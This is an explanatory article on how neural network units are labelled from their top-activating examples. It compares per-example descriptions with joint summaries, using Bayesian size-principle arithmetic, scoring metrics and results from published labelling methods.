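# One summary of many top-activating examples, or a description of each: how neural network units are labelled

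## Units, top-activating examples and labels

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers from the list before it. Training sets the weights used to compute those numbers, and nobody decides in advance what any one number should mean. Researchers in automated interpretability try to find out after training, using other AI models for most of the reading. They collect the inputs to which one part of a network responds most strongly, and a language model writes a short description, called a label, of what that part seems to respond to. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives "legal clauses" as a typical label.

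The model can describe each collected input separately or summarize them all in one text. The choice matters most for parts of a network that respond to several unrelated things, because a single summary can leave some of them out.

### Units and their activations

Here, a unit is any single part of a network that gets a label. In a language model, the unit is usually a neuron. Feldhus and Kopf place neurons in the feed-forward part of a layer. This part multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix with one column per neuron, applies a nonlinear function to each result, and multiplies the resulting vector by a second matrix. A neuron's activation on an input is the output of the nonlinear function for that neuron. A high activation means a strong response, and they define a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive.

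Convolutional image networks, an older kind, have channels instead. A channel applies one small filter at every position of the picture, producing a grid of values that are high where the pattern it responds to occurs. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) calls a channel a neuron, as much of the literature does, and averages the grid over all positions to get one number per picture. Language models need a similar step because a neuron has a separate activation for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), which introduces a labelling method for language models, ranks whole excerpts by their mean activation.

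However a unit's activations are averaged, each input gets a single number, so inputs can be sorted by that number. Researchers run a large dataset through the network, record the unit's activation on each input, and keep the inputs with the highest activations. An exemplar is an input that the unit responds to strongly, or the relevant part of one. The exemplar set is the collection of exemplars given to the explainer, the model that writes the description.

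The template for labelling neurons in language models comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to Atkinson and Feucht's university course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the team ran 50,000 text excerpts through the network and based each neuron's label on the 20 that activated it most. Later methods differ in which examples they use and how many.

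*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) shows a set of top-activating examples that includes somebody wanting to "quickly circle back", people "forced to retreat", and a remark about the term "regression". The explainer's label describes prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often with the sense of a return or reversal. None of these three snippets would have suggested that label on its own.

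### Polysemantic units and superposition

If every unit were monosemantic, meaning that it responded to one concept, labelling it would take little more than sorting examples by activation. But many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to two or more unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out on very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. On this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction, which is a pattern of activation across many units, rather than a unit to itself. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to one another, so with more concepts than dimensions some directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a recent review, starts from this point, and *Towards a mathematical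 theory of superposition* (2026) argues similarly that with more concepts than neurons, some neurons have to be polysemantic. One of the toy networks had to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present all the time, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest; when each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active concept also registers along each neighbour's direction at about 0.31 of its strength (the cosine of 72 degrees). This interference does little harm because rare concepts seldom occur together and a nonlinear step filters out small values. Polysemantic units have been observed, but superposition is still a theory of why they exist, and Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of their work on toy networks carries over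 to real ones.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the main attempt to get the concepts back out. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active parts out of many. If φ(x) is the layer's vector of activations on input x, then, in the notation of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, the activation of SAE feature i is

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(\phi(x) - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

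where W is a matrix of learned weights, the two b terms are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The SAE then rebuilds the original vector as a sum, adding to the offset b_d each feature's own direction multiplied by its activation. Training rewards a faithful rebuild from few active features. In the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues labelled, fewer than 60 features were active at once, although one of those SAEs had about 131,000 in all.

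Researchers label an SAE feature as they would any other unit, since it has an activation on every input and they can sort inputs by that activation. SAEs are meant to produce monosemantic features, for which a single label would be natural, but a particular feature may not be monosemantic.

### Four steps from exemplars to a label

Most labelling methods fit one outline:

1. Choose the exemplars.
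2. Describe them.
3. Reduce the descriptions to a label.
4. Score the label against the unit's real activations.

The differences that matter here lie in the second and third steps, which some methods run together.

A per-example description is a text that the explainer writes from one exemplar without seeing the others. Twenty exemplars give twenty texts, which may not agree. A joint summary is one label for the whole set. The explainer may write it directly from the exemplars, in which case steps 2 and 3 are a single model call. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), the explainer sees up to five top-activating samples, each a picture with text, and must complete the sentence "this neuron activates for ..." once, briefly and without hedging. According to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), the existing approach for image models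 works the same way. The explainer receives the top k images and a prompt, and returns one explanation.

Two mixed forms sit between these. One describes each exemplar and then summarises the descriptions. Bai and colleagues had BLIP, an image-captioning model, caption each top-activating picture. GPT-3.5 Turbo then received only the captions and wrote five candidate labels summarising what most of them had in common. A later stage picks one of the five by generating new pictures from each candidate and checking which pictures activate the unit. The models in that 2024 pipeline are old now, but the design is still in use. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which labels SAE features of image models, the explainer receives a list of captions of image patches, each with an activation on a scale from 0 to 10. One of the published prompts includes a patch of green grass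 at 5.00 and a patch of cloudy sky at 6.00, so the explainer's label must either cover both or leave at least one out.

The other mixed form groups the exemplars first and then summarises each group. PRISM, the method from *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, takes 1,000 excerpts from the top one per cent of a unit's activations and converts each into a vector that represents its meaning. K-means clustering then sorts the vectors into five groups. The explainer receives the 20 strongest excerpts from one group at a time and writes a label for that group, so each unit gets five labels. If the five labels have nearly the same meaning, the unit is probably monosemantic. *NeuronScope* (2026) also splits a neuron's behaviour into components before explaining it, then revises the explanation using the neuron's measured activations.

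In these terms, the "describe each, then summarise" method still ends in a joint summary, but the summarising model receives captions instead of the pictures it would receive in a single call. Grouping the examples first changes the number of labels a unit may have.

### How researchers score a label

A label is a claim about when a unit will activate, and four scores for testing that claim come up repeatedly.

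- The simulation score, from Bills and colleagues, is the correlation between a unit's real activations and those that a model predicts from the label alone.
- The detection score, from Paulo and colleagues, measures how well a judge model that has only the label can tell passages that activate the unit from passages that do not.
- The fuzzing score, also theirs, measures how well such a judge can tell passages with the correct tokens highlighted from passages with the wrong ones highlighted.
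- AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly drawn input of the labelled concept activates the unit more than a random control input does; 0.5 is what guessing would give.

AUC needs no judge model, only a supply of inputs that match the label. *CoSy* (2024), which brought it into the evaluation of neuron labels, gets them by having an image generator draw the label, and compares the unit's activations on those pictures with its activations on natural images of random concepts. If K is the set of activations on concept inputs and C the set on controls, then

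$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{|C|\,|K|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{k \in K}\mathbf{1}[c < k]$$

which is the share of all control–concept pairs in which the concept input wins. Suppose two concept inputs activate a unit at 0.9 and 0.4, and two controls at 0.5 and 0.1. The concept input is ahead in three of the four pairs, and the AUC is 0.75.

Detection uses the label to sort passages by whether they activate the feature, so a label can fail by being too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group behind the detection and fuzzing scores, gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it covers nearly every activating passage but also many that do not activate the feature. "Stop after don't" is too narrow because it covers only activating passages but misses those with "won't". For polysemantic units, the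 more relevant failure is a label that is too narrow, since it may leave out an entire unrelated concept.

Early labels scored poorly. In 2023, OpenAI reported that a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 GPT-2 XL labels, or about one in 300, reached a simulation score of 0.8. *NeuronScope* has since reported higher correlations than single-pass labelling on three open language models. A label can score well and still be incomplete, because scores can miss a hidden concept, especially when the test uses only the highest-activating inputs. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues say in *Beyond Top Activations* that crowdsourced evaluations typically use only those inputs.

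### Two claims about the joint summary

The case for summarising is that it gives more coherent labels. Bai and colleagues say their method captures higher-level concepts "in a more semantically coherent manner" than earlier methods. They based that remark on looking at sample labels. The earlier methods either choose from a fixed list of concepts or use a captioning model with narrow training, and none of them describes the same exemplars one by one without summarising the descriptions. So the remark is some evidence that the whole pipeline produces good labels, but rather weak evidence that summarising is the reason.

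The objection to a joint summary is that it hides mixed behaviour. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* raises this objection to single descriptions in general, and OpenAI had already conceded in 2023 that a highly polysemantic neuron may have no accurate short description.

These two claims can both be true, even of the same label, because coherence is a property of the text, while concealment depends on how the text relates to the unit. Zhang and Wang imagine a unit that activates only on mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles. An explainer shown both kinds of passage might write "famous proper names". That label is tidier and easier to read than separate descriptions, but it is wrong about almost every famous name. The explainer could also have written "Socrates, or Los Angeles", which is still one label and hides nothing. If a unit is monosemantic, a summary can leave out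 the incidental details of each example without hiding anything about the unit.

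## What one example and what many examples can show

Every exemplar in a set activates the unit, so the set contains no counterexamples, and labels of very different breadth can fit all of it. For example, a photograph of a pile of oranges fits the labels "oranges", "orange-coloured things" and "colourful things". People face the same problem when they learn what a word means from a few examples of its correct use. Cognitive scientists model that kind of learning with Bayesian inference. One part of their model, the size principle, gives a way to calculate how strongly one or more exemplars support a narrow label over a broad one.

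### The size principle

Suppose n examples come at random from a concept h that has |h| members. Every member is equally likely each time, so the probability of getting those particular examples, which is the likelihood of h, is

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid h) = \begin{cases} \left(\dfrac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n} & \text{if all } n \text{ examples belong to } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Bayes' rule multiplies this likelihood by a prior, which is how plausible the concept was before any examples. If the priors are equal, the smallest concept that contains all the examples is the most probable, and its odds over any larger concept grow exponentially with n.

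Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, illustrate this with a computer program that prints 2, 16 and 4. Between 1 and 100 there are 7 powers of two and 50 even numbers. The number 2 alone favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 50/7, or about 7 to 1. All three numbers together favour it by (50/7)³, or about 364 to 1. A program that printed arbitrary even numbers could have produced three powers of two, but it would be a suspicious coincidence. People seem to reason roughly like this. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, tested the size principle on diverse datasets and found support for it.

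### One pile of oranges, then four orange things

The following collection is made up to show the arithmetic, and none of its figures comes from a real dataset or a real unit. It has 10,000 images:

- 20 show piles of oranges.
- 200 show orange-coloured things, including the piles.
- 300 show signs, none of them orange.
- 2,000 show colourful things, including all of the above.

Suppose the explainer sees one exemplar, a pile of oranges. The likelihood of that exemplar is 1/20 under the label "piles of oranges", 1/200 under "orange-coloured" and 1/2,000 under "colourful". With equal priors, the narrowest label is therefore 10 times as probable as the next. If the unit in fact responds to anything orange-coloured, that label is wrong, and it takes only modest bad luck to make this mistake, because one in ten orange-coloured images shows a pile of oranges.

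A single exemplar can favour a label even more detailed than "piles of oranges". If only two of the images show a pile of oranges on a market stall, and the exemplar is one of them, "a pile of oranges on a market stall" beats "piles of oranges" by another 10 to 1. The smallest concept that contains a photograph is that photograph alone, so with a single exemplar, only the prior keeps the label from describing everything in the frame.

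If the explainer now sees a pile of oranges, a traffic cone, a life jacket and a pumpkin, the likelihood of "piles of oranges" drops to zero, because three of the four exemplars are not piles of oranges. "Orange-coloured" has a likelihood of (1/200)⁴ and "colourful" one of (1/2,000)⁴, a ratio of 10,000 to 1. The extra exemplars have ruled out the label that was too narrow and made the label that was too broad very unlikely. Four separate descriptions would contain the same evidence only if each mentioned the colour, and somebody would still have to compare them. The claim that joint summaries are more coherent rests on this inference, which is a good one when a unit responds to one concept.

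The formula assumes that exemplars are drawn at random, but researchers usually pick them for their high activations. Suppose a unit responds to everything orange but most strongly to piles of oranges. Its top four exemplars might all be piles of oranges, and the formula would then wrongly favour "piles of oranges" over "orange-coloured" by 10,000 to 1.

### A dropped minority and a vague label

As it stands, the formula gives a concept a likelihood of zero as soon as one exemplar fails to fit. That is too strict for real units, which may activate on the occasional stray input. So let each exemplar have a 0.1 probability of being noise, meaning an image drawn at random from all 10,000. An exemplar that belongs to h then has a likelihood of

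$$\frac{0.9}{|h|} + \frac{0.1}{10{,}000} = \frac{0.9}{|h|} + 0.00001$$

and one that does not belong has a likelihood of 0.00001. An orange thing therefore counts 0.00451 towards "orange-coloured" and 0.00046 towards "colourful", while a sign counts 0.00001 towards the first and 0.00046 towards the second.

If the exemplars are three orange things and one sign, "orange-coloured" scores 0.00451³ × 0.00001, or about 9.2 × 10⁻¹³, and "colourful" scores 0.00046⁴, or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The narrower label scores about 20 times higher, but choosing it means treating the sign as noise. If the unit does respond to signs, the label omits a minority of what the unit responds to, though it is still clear, specific and right about three of the four exemplars.

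With two orange things and two signs, "colourful" wins by about 22 to 1. It covers every exemplar, but also 1,500 images that are neither orange nor signs. "Colourful" is vague enough to make a reader suspicious, whereas nothing in "orange-coloured" suggests that the set included a sign.

There is a fifth candidate, "orange-coloured or a sign", which covers 500 images. The table gives each label's likelihood relative to that of "colourful".

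| Label | Images covered | Three orange things, one sign | Two orange things, two signs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Orange-coloured | 200 | 20 | 0.045 |
| Signs | 300 | below 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Colourful | 2,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Orange-coloured or a sign | 500 | 240 | 240 |

The either-or label beats the others in both cases. Its lead over "orange-coloured" is about 12 to 1 with one sign in the set and about 5,300 to 1 with two. So the combined exemplars still contain evidence of a second concept. That evidence goes unused only when the explainer has to name one concept, which in Bayesian terms gives every either-or label a prior of zero. A prompt that asks for one brief completion of "this neuron activates for ..." comes close to imposing that restriction.

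The same arithmetic shows roughly how large a minority a label can miss. If one or two of twenty exemplars are signs, "orange-coloured" is the best label even when either-or labels are allowed. That seems right, since two strays in twenty are unremarkable at a noise rate of 0.1. With three signs the two labels are almost level, and with four the either-or label is favoured by nearly 500 to 1. An explainer limited to one concept would keep "orange-coloured" up to seven signs, more than a third of the set, and switch to "colourful" at eight.

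Labels that join concepts with "or" need some prior penalty, because the best-fitting one is always a list of the exemplars themselves. A "concept" consisting of just the four images in the set beats "orange-coloured or a sign" by more than 200 million to 1, but it predicts nothing about a fifth image. A set of separate descriptions that nobody has summarised is not far from such a list. The size principle does not determine how large the penalty should be, but the choice can change the label. In the set with one sign, a penalty heavier than about 12 to 1 brings back "orange-coloured", which leaves out the sign.

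### Where language models depart from the formula

The calculation needs a list of candidate concepts with a known size and prior for each, which explainers don't have. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) contrasts Bayesian rule learners, which start with a library of logical concepts, with language models, which have neither such built-in concepts nor a programmed procedure for probabilistic inference. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, added Bayesian inference to a language model, using hypotheses written in English, and *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) uses hypotheses that mix English with code. But an explainer that only receives exemplars and writes a label generalises only in the ways it learned in training. Researchers have studied this kind of generalisation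 on numbers, words and ciphers, so applying their results to the labelling of units is an inference.

Padmanabhan and colleagues tested for the size principle directly. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, up to four numbers or cities and asked whether another one belonged with them. Without further help, the models showed little preference for the smallest concept that fitted. Llama 3 8B answered "yes" to 85% of the number questions, compared with 24% for people. When the researchers added each number's properties to the prompt (for example, that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two), GPT-4o's answers came close to people's. The other models improved less consistently, and Gemma 2 9B showed no clear pattern. GPT-4o could already identify such properties almost perfectly when asked about them one at a time, so its earlier answers were not due to a lack of knowledge.

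This is at most weak support for describing each exemplar before summarising. Describing exemplars also puts their properties into words, but the prompts in that experiment listed the relevant properties accurately, and a caption may leave them out.

*Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with Bongard problems, in which the solver must say what separates six pictures on the left from six on the right. In one of the paper's strategies, the model describes each picture in a separate context and then answers from the descriptions alone. In one puzzle, each left-hand picture contains one line and each right-hand picture contains two. Someone describing a single left-hand picture could reasonably mention a curve or a centred object without counting the lines. Likewise, the caption "a traffic cone on a road"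 omits the colour needed for the summary.

The pull towards detail from a single example also appears in practice. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) ran a similar number task on o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. Given one number, o1-mini mostly accepted that number and rejected the rest, while people generalised to nearby numbers or to multiples. With four examples, o1-mini matched the Bayesian model's predictions about as closely as people did. The best-fitting Bayesian variant they tried on o1-mini's answers ignored priors and chose the concept with the highest likelihood, which after one example is the smallest concept available. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B generalised less systematically. All of these models are old now, and Bazigaran and Sohn call for tests on newer ones.

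More recent work suggests that some language models don't compare candidate concepts. In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) gave five small models lists of four words from one category, such as birds, and measured how the earlier words changed the internal representation of the last. They could predict much of that change by averaging the four words' vectors and applying one fixed linear transformation, which strengthens some directions and weakens others. The same transformation worked on categories they hadn't used to fit it. If explainers do something similar, averaging two orange things and two signs might lead to a vague label without "orange-coloured or a sign" ever being a candidate. This is speculation, because every list in the experiment came from a single category and the models had at most 7 billion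 parameters.

Order matters too. When Lepori and colleagues shuffled the words, the cosine similarity between the representations of context before and after shuffling averaged about 0.6 at best, where 1 would mean the same direction. An explainer might therefore write a different label for the same exemplars in a different order. Shuffling the exemplars cannot change the Bayesian likelihood, because it is a product.

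Noise also has less regular effects than the 0.1 in the worked example implies, since that figure makes every stray exemplar count against a label by the same factor. In *Patterns Over Principles*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models to infer a rule from ten examples and warned the models that some might be corrupted. With one corrupted example in ten, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 68.3% to 75.3% on one kind of cipher and fell from 48.0% to 34.7% on another. Even where overall accuracy stayed the same, the set of problems a model solved could change. In one case, only 70% of problems had the same outcome with and without noise. This makes it hard to predict from the proportions in a mixed exemplar set alone whether an explainer will drop the sign or fall back on "colourful".

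## Describing each example separately

A model that describes one exemplar at a time has no information about the unit. A caption such as "a traffic cone on a road" fits a unit that responds to orange, cones or tarmac, and only the captions of the unit's other exemplars can narrow that down.

Later steps cannot recover what the captioner leaves out. *AudioSAE* (2026) labels SAE features of audio models using a captioning model that was trained mainly on music and other sounds, and its captions missed phonetic details of speech. Bai and colleagues expect a similar gap in image networks, since captions may not mention contrast or the arrangement of shapes. Captions can also introduce errors. *AND* (Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) labels neurons of audio networks from captions of the five clips that activate each one most. For one neuron, the clips were church bells, an alarm clock, a creaking door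 and two recordings of clapping, yet its label mentions a frog croaking.

### From pictures to a label in Describe-and-Dissect

Describe-and-Dissect (Bai et al., 2024) is the best-documented method of this kind. It uses BLIP to caption pictures and GPT-3.5 Turbo to summarise the captions.

Before captioning, the pipeline crops the pictures to the regions that the channel responds to. It picks the threshold that best separates strongly activated positions from weakly activated ones, draws boxes around the regions above it, and cuts out the largest boxes that don't overlap too much. It then adds these crops to the original pictures and takes the highest-activating images from the combined pool. Cropping removes background that BLIP might otherwise describe. The whole pictures stay in the pool because a crop can lose context. For one channel in an early layer, the crops showed only blue, while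 the whole pictures revealed an aquatic theme.

GPT-3.5 shortens each caption separately by deleting unnecessary details. It also reads the captions together and writes candidate labels of one to five words, under instructions to cover "most, not necessarily all" of their similarities. The prompt includes two worked examples. In the first, captions of a red tractor, ottoman, dress, car and cable spool get the label "red-themed scenes". The second shows GPT-3.5 how to leave out an exemplar that doesn't fit. Four of its captions describe textured or patterned backgrounds and the fifth describes a white windmill with a red door, and the sample answer is "multicolored textiles".

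To choose among the five candidates, the pipeline has Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draw ten pictures of each. It runs all fifty through the network and ranks them by how strongly they activate the unit. For each candidate, it squares the ranks of the five best pictures and averages them, so a low average is good. If $r_j$ is candidate j's place among the five by this average (1 is best), and $s_j$ is the average visual similarity between its generated pictures and the unit's real exemplars, then

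$$\text{score}_j = (5 - r_j)\, s_j$$

and the candidate with the highest score becomes the label. The selection step helps a little. On 200 neurons, people rated the first candidate 3.84 out of 5 on average and the selected one 3.97.

This step can reject a wrong candidate, but it does little to penalise an incomplete one. Suppose a unit responds equally to orange things and to signs. Pictures made from the label "orange-coloured objects" would all activate it strongly, so omitting signs from the label would not affect the score, except perhaps by slightly lowering the visual similarity. Bai and colleagues also tried a variant that returns several candidates as labels.

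### What happened without the summary

The most direct evidence on summarising comes from a test in which Bai and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 from the pipeline. The raw BLIP captions became the candidate labels, so each unit's label was the caption of a single image.

They report two problems with the captions. Some repeated nonsensical elements, a fault they also saw in BLIP's successor, BLIP-2. Others fitted only the image they came from. For example, one neuron got the label "pile of oranges", which described the fourth image in its set but missed what the images shared, the colour orange. The size principle predicts this error when a label is based on one exemplar.

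These are a few failures that the researchers chose to show. They collected no ratings for this test and don't say how many neurons got worse labels, or whether any got better ones.

Removing GPT-3.5 removed both the comparison between captions and the shortening of each caption, which cleans up the repeated nonsense. A method could clean each caption separately without ever writing a joint summary. Only the oranges example shows a failure to combine information across exemplars, and even there the test used one caption in place of the whole set. The example is therefore decent evidence against using a single caption as a label, but much weaker evidence against keeping the whole set of captions.

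In another qualitative test, GPT-4o, which handles both pictures and text, replaced both BLIP and GPT-3.5. The labels were similar in many of the examples, but the original pair seemed to do better where BLIP wrote better captions.

Bai and colleagues tested different models for writing the summary, using 26 neurons from the output layer of ResNet-50, an image network whose output neurons each stand for a known class. On one measure of text similarity, the match between label and class name rose from 0.14 with GPT-3.5 to 0.45 with GPT-4 Turbo and 0.47 with Llama 2. GPT-3.5 may have scored low only because the 26 neurons were an unlucky sample for it, since the same pipeline with GPT-3.5 averaged 0.46 over all 1,000 neurons in the layer.

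### Ratings of the whole method

Describe-and-Dissect did well with human raters. Bai and colleagues showed crowd workers the ten top images for a neuron and four labels, each from a different method. Workers rated every label from 1 to 5 and picked the best. The table gives the results for Describe-and-Dissect and its closest rival, CLIP-Dissect, which matches a neuron to a concept from a list fixed in advance.

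| Network | Method | Mean rating | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.89% |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.11% |
| ResNet-18 | Describe-and-Dissect | 4.14 | 54.67% |
| ResNet-18 | CLIP-Dissect | 3.52 | 19.39% |

The ResNet-50 study covered 800 neurons in four intermediate layers, with three workers per neuron. The researchers threw out about a quarter of the responses because the worker's choice of best label contradicted their own ratings of the labels.

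Like the sample labels, these ratings compare whole methods, so the lead over CLIP-Dissect could come from the cropping, the free-form captions, the summary or the test on generated pictures. Workers also judged whether a label accurately described *most* of the ten images, so a label that ignored two signs among eight orange things could still get full marks. Bai and colleagues advise treating such results with caution, partly because the choice of top images to show can favour one method.

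Describe-and-Dissect did less well in a later test by Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), who scored labels for 100 neurons near the output of ResNet-50 in *LINE*. Its AUC was 0.85, slightly below CLIP-Dissect's 0.87 and well below the 0.97 of their own method. They also correlated each neuron's activations across a whole dataset with how well each image matched the label. On that measure Describe-and-Dissect beat CLIP-Dissect, 0.066 to 0.033, although both correlations are tiny. They attribute the low AUC to cropping, arguing that some crops are unrecognisable and lead to overly broad labels such as "various perched creatures". That contradicts Bai and colleagues, who found that cropping improved their labels. The disagreement is unresolved, because the evidence for cropping is a set of examples and the AUC scores again compare whole methods rather than isolating the effect of cropping.

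*AR&D* (Faisal, Huy and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar pipeline to audio. One model captions the four most representative clips for each SAE feature, and Llama 3 70B then names the sound-related concept that the captions share. Experts rated 50 of these labels 4.29 out of 5 on average, against 2.13 for labels of raw activations. But every version compared in the study ends in the same kind of summary, and the versions differ in which units they label or how they choose the clips. The pipeline also labels only the 5,000 features whose top clips are most alike, which leaves out many of the units where a summary would be most likely to hide differences between the clips.

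### Counting descriptors

A researcher can summarize the separate descriptions or count how many of them mention each concept. *Towards Generating Informative Textual Description for Neurons in Language Models* (Mondal, Garodia and colleagues, 2024) uses the counting method on BERT, a 2018 language model.

Their inputs were about 87,000 Amazon product reviews. Two language models wrote short descriptors for each review, such as "nice smelling" or "cardboard box". The researchers clustered descriptors with similar meanings and ended up with 26, including "Battery / Charging" and "Taste / Flavor". A language model then went through the reviews one at a time and answered yes or no to whether each descriptor applied. For each neuron, the exemplar set was the top one per cent of reviews by activation in one half of the data, which came to 435 reviews. The frequency of descriptor c in that set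 is

$$f(c) = \frac{\text{number of times } c \text{ occurs}}{\text{number of times any descriptor occurs}}$$

and the neuron gets every descriptor whose frequency exceeds a threshold t.

The threshold t determines whether a minority concept is kept. Suppose 300 of a neuron's 435 reviews are about taste and the other 135 are about batteries. If each review has one descriptor, the frequencies are 0.69 and 0.31. A threshold of 0.25 keeps both, while a threshold of 0.35 drops batteries. If every review also has the descriptor "price", then "price" has a frequency of 0.50, taste falls to 0.34 and batteries to 0.16. At a threshold of 0.35, the neuron's only label would be "price", which may be common in reviews generally and have nothing to do with the neuron.

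Mondal and colleagues had a version of this problem. The descriptors "Positive", "Product Quality" and "User Experience" were so broad that they had high activations for more than 80% of neurons, and the researchers removed all three by hand. Comparing each descriptor's frequency in the exemplar set with its frequency in the full dataset might have filtered them out automatically.

The researchers ran the method separately on two halves of the data and compared the labels for ten neurons. The overlap peaked at 95% when the threshold t was 0.35. Since the frequencies add up to one, at most two descriptors can pass that threshold, and a neuron that responded equally to three concepts would get no label. The threshold that gave the most repeatable labels is therefore a poor one for finding minority concepts.

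Lowering the threshold also makes tagging errors more of a problem. When a person checked the yes-or-no answers on a sample of 690 reviews, only 76% of the "yes" answers were right, so a descriptor that turns up in a few per cent of the reviews may reflect only tagging errors.

The two most frequent descriptors for each neuron had a precision of 75% and a recall of 50%. The reference list had three descriptors per neuron, so the highest possible recall was 67%. But ChatGPT produced that list by tagging the same kind of top-activating reviews, so the test measures how well the method counts topics in the exemplar set. It does not measure whether the neuron would respond to new reviews on those topics.

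### Disagreement between descriptions

Counting keeps a record that a joint summary usually doesn't. In the invented example, a reader can see the split of 300 to 135 and lower the threshold to restore the batteries. If the summary were "food and drink", the reader would have to go back to the exemplars to learn that they included batteries.

Agreement among captions can also be used to measure how interpretable a neuron is. Wu and colleagues sorted the sentences of all their audio captions into 11 topics and called a neuron interpretable if at least four of its five top captions shared a topic. The proportion of uninterpretable neurons fell from the early layers to the late ones in a network trained with labelled sounds throughout, but stayed about the same in a network that had learned mostly from unlabelled sound.

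This is a crude measure of polysemanticity. A neuron with three captions about bells and two about rain fails the test just as a neuron with five unrelated captions does, although the first pattern is much more informative. Captions also often comment on recording quality, so five unrelated sounds could count as agreeing because all five recordings were clear. And as the traffic cone shows, captions can differ in wording even when the exemplars share the property that matters. Disagreement is a reason to look at the exemplars again, but it doesn't prove that a unit is polysemantic.

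### The nearest thing to a measured comparison

No vision, audio or text study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have labelled the same network units from the same exemplars, with and without a joint summary, and scored both sets of labels. A few experiments come close to this comparison.

Wu and colleagues report the closest figures for network units. They tested output neurons of audio networks, where the right answer is one of 50 known sound classes. In one method, Llama 2 read a summary of the top captions and picked a class. The other method kept the captions separate. It computed how similar each class name was to every caption in the dataset and chose the class whose similarities best tracked the neuron's activations.

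| Audio network | Class picked from the summary | Class matched to separate captions |
|---|---:|---:|
| AST | 72% | 100% |
| BEATs, all layers fine-tuned | 52% | 76% |
| BEATs, only the last layer trained on the classes | 16% | 58% |

Separate captions score much higher, but the comparison was uneven. Matching used every clip and its activation, while the summary used only the five strongest and five weakest clips. The figures for matching are also for the best of five ways of computing the match, which ranged from 2% to 100% correct on AST.

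In the hidden layers, the order reversed: the researchers rated labels for 120 neurons themselves, and the summaries averaged 3.49 out of 5 while the matched concepts averaged 3.24. The matching method had a different limitation here, because it had to choose from an existing list of sound concepts. For the neuron that responded to bells and clapping, it chose "bell-ringers crucifying".

Zaigrajew and colleagues' method proposes one concept after another, generates pictures of each, and keeps the concept with the highest average activation. At the end, a language model summarises the top three concepts into a more general one, which is scored the same way. In a run with twenty rounds of proposals, the summary scored highest for about 4% of neurons, roughly what one would expect from a single candidate among twenty or more. For one unit, "table-based exercise" scored lower than "weightlifting".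 Average activation tends to favour a narrow concept that the unit responds to strongly, even if a broader one covers more of its behaviour.

The cleanest comparison is from neuroscience, where Matsuyama, Nishimoto and Takagi (2025), in *LaVCa*, labelled voxels, small blocks of brain tissue in a scan. For each voxel, they found the images that should activate it most, captioned each image separately, and then either joined the captions end to end or had GPT-4o extract common keywords for a short sentence. They scored each text by how well its similarity to captions of new images predicted the voxel's measured activity. Joining more captions, up to ten, improved the predictions but made the text very long. The short summaries reached comparable accuracy.

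In that experiment, a summary lost little of what the separate captions contained. But when Matsuyama and colleagues cut the label from a sentence built on five keywords to a single keyword, the correlation with brain activity fell from 0.246 to 0.205 for one participant, and by similar amounts for the other three. A voxel pools the activity of many neurons, so describing one may well take more words than describing a typical unit in an artificial network.

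## Summarising the examples into one label

Some joint-summary methods score many candidate texts against the exemplar set and keep the best one, while others prompt a language model for a one-sentence summary. Most of these methods assume that the exemplars have one thing in common.

### Scoring texts against the whole set

MILAN, which Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, labels the units of image networks. For each unit it takes the 15 images with the highest activations, each with a mask that marks the regions where the unit was most active. It then looks for the description d that has the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) with this exemplar set E:

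$$\mathrm{pmi}(d;E)=\log p(d\mid E)-\log p(d)$$

Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe those regions with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for an arbitrary unit. Subtracting log p(d) penalises generic text, because a phrase that people use for many units has a high p(d).

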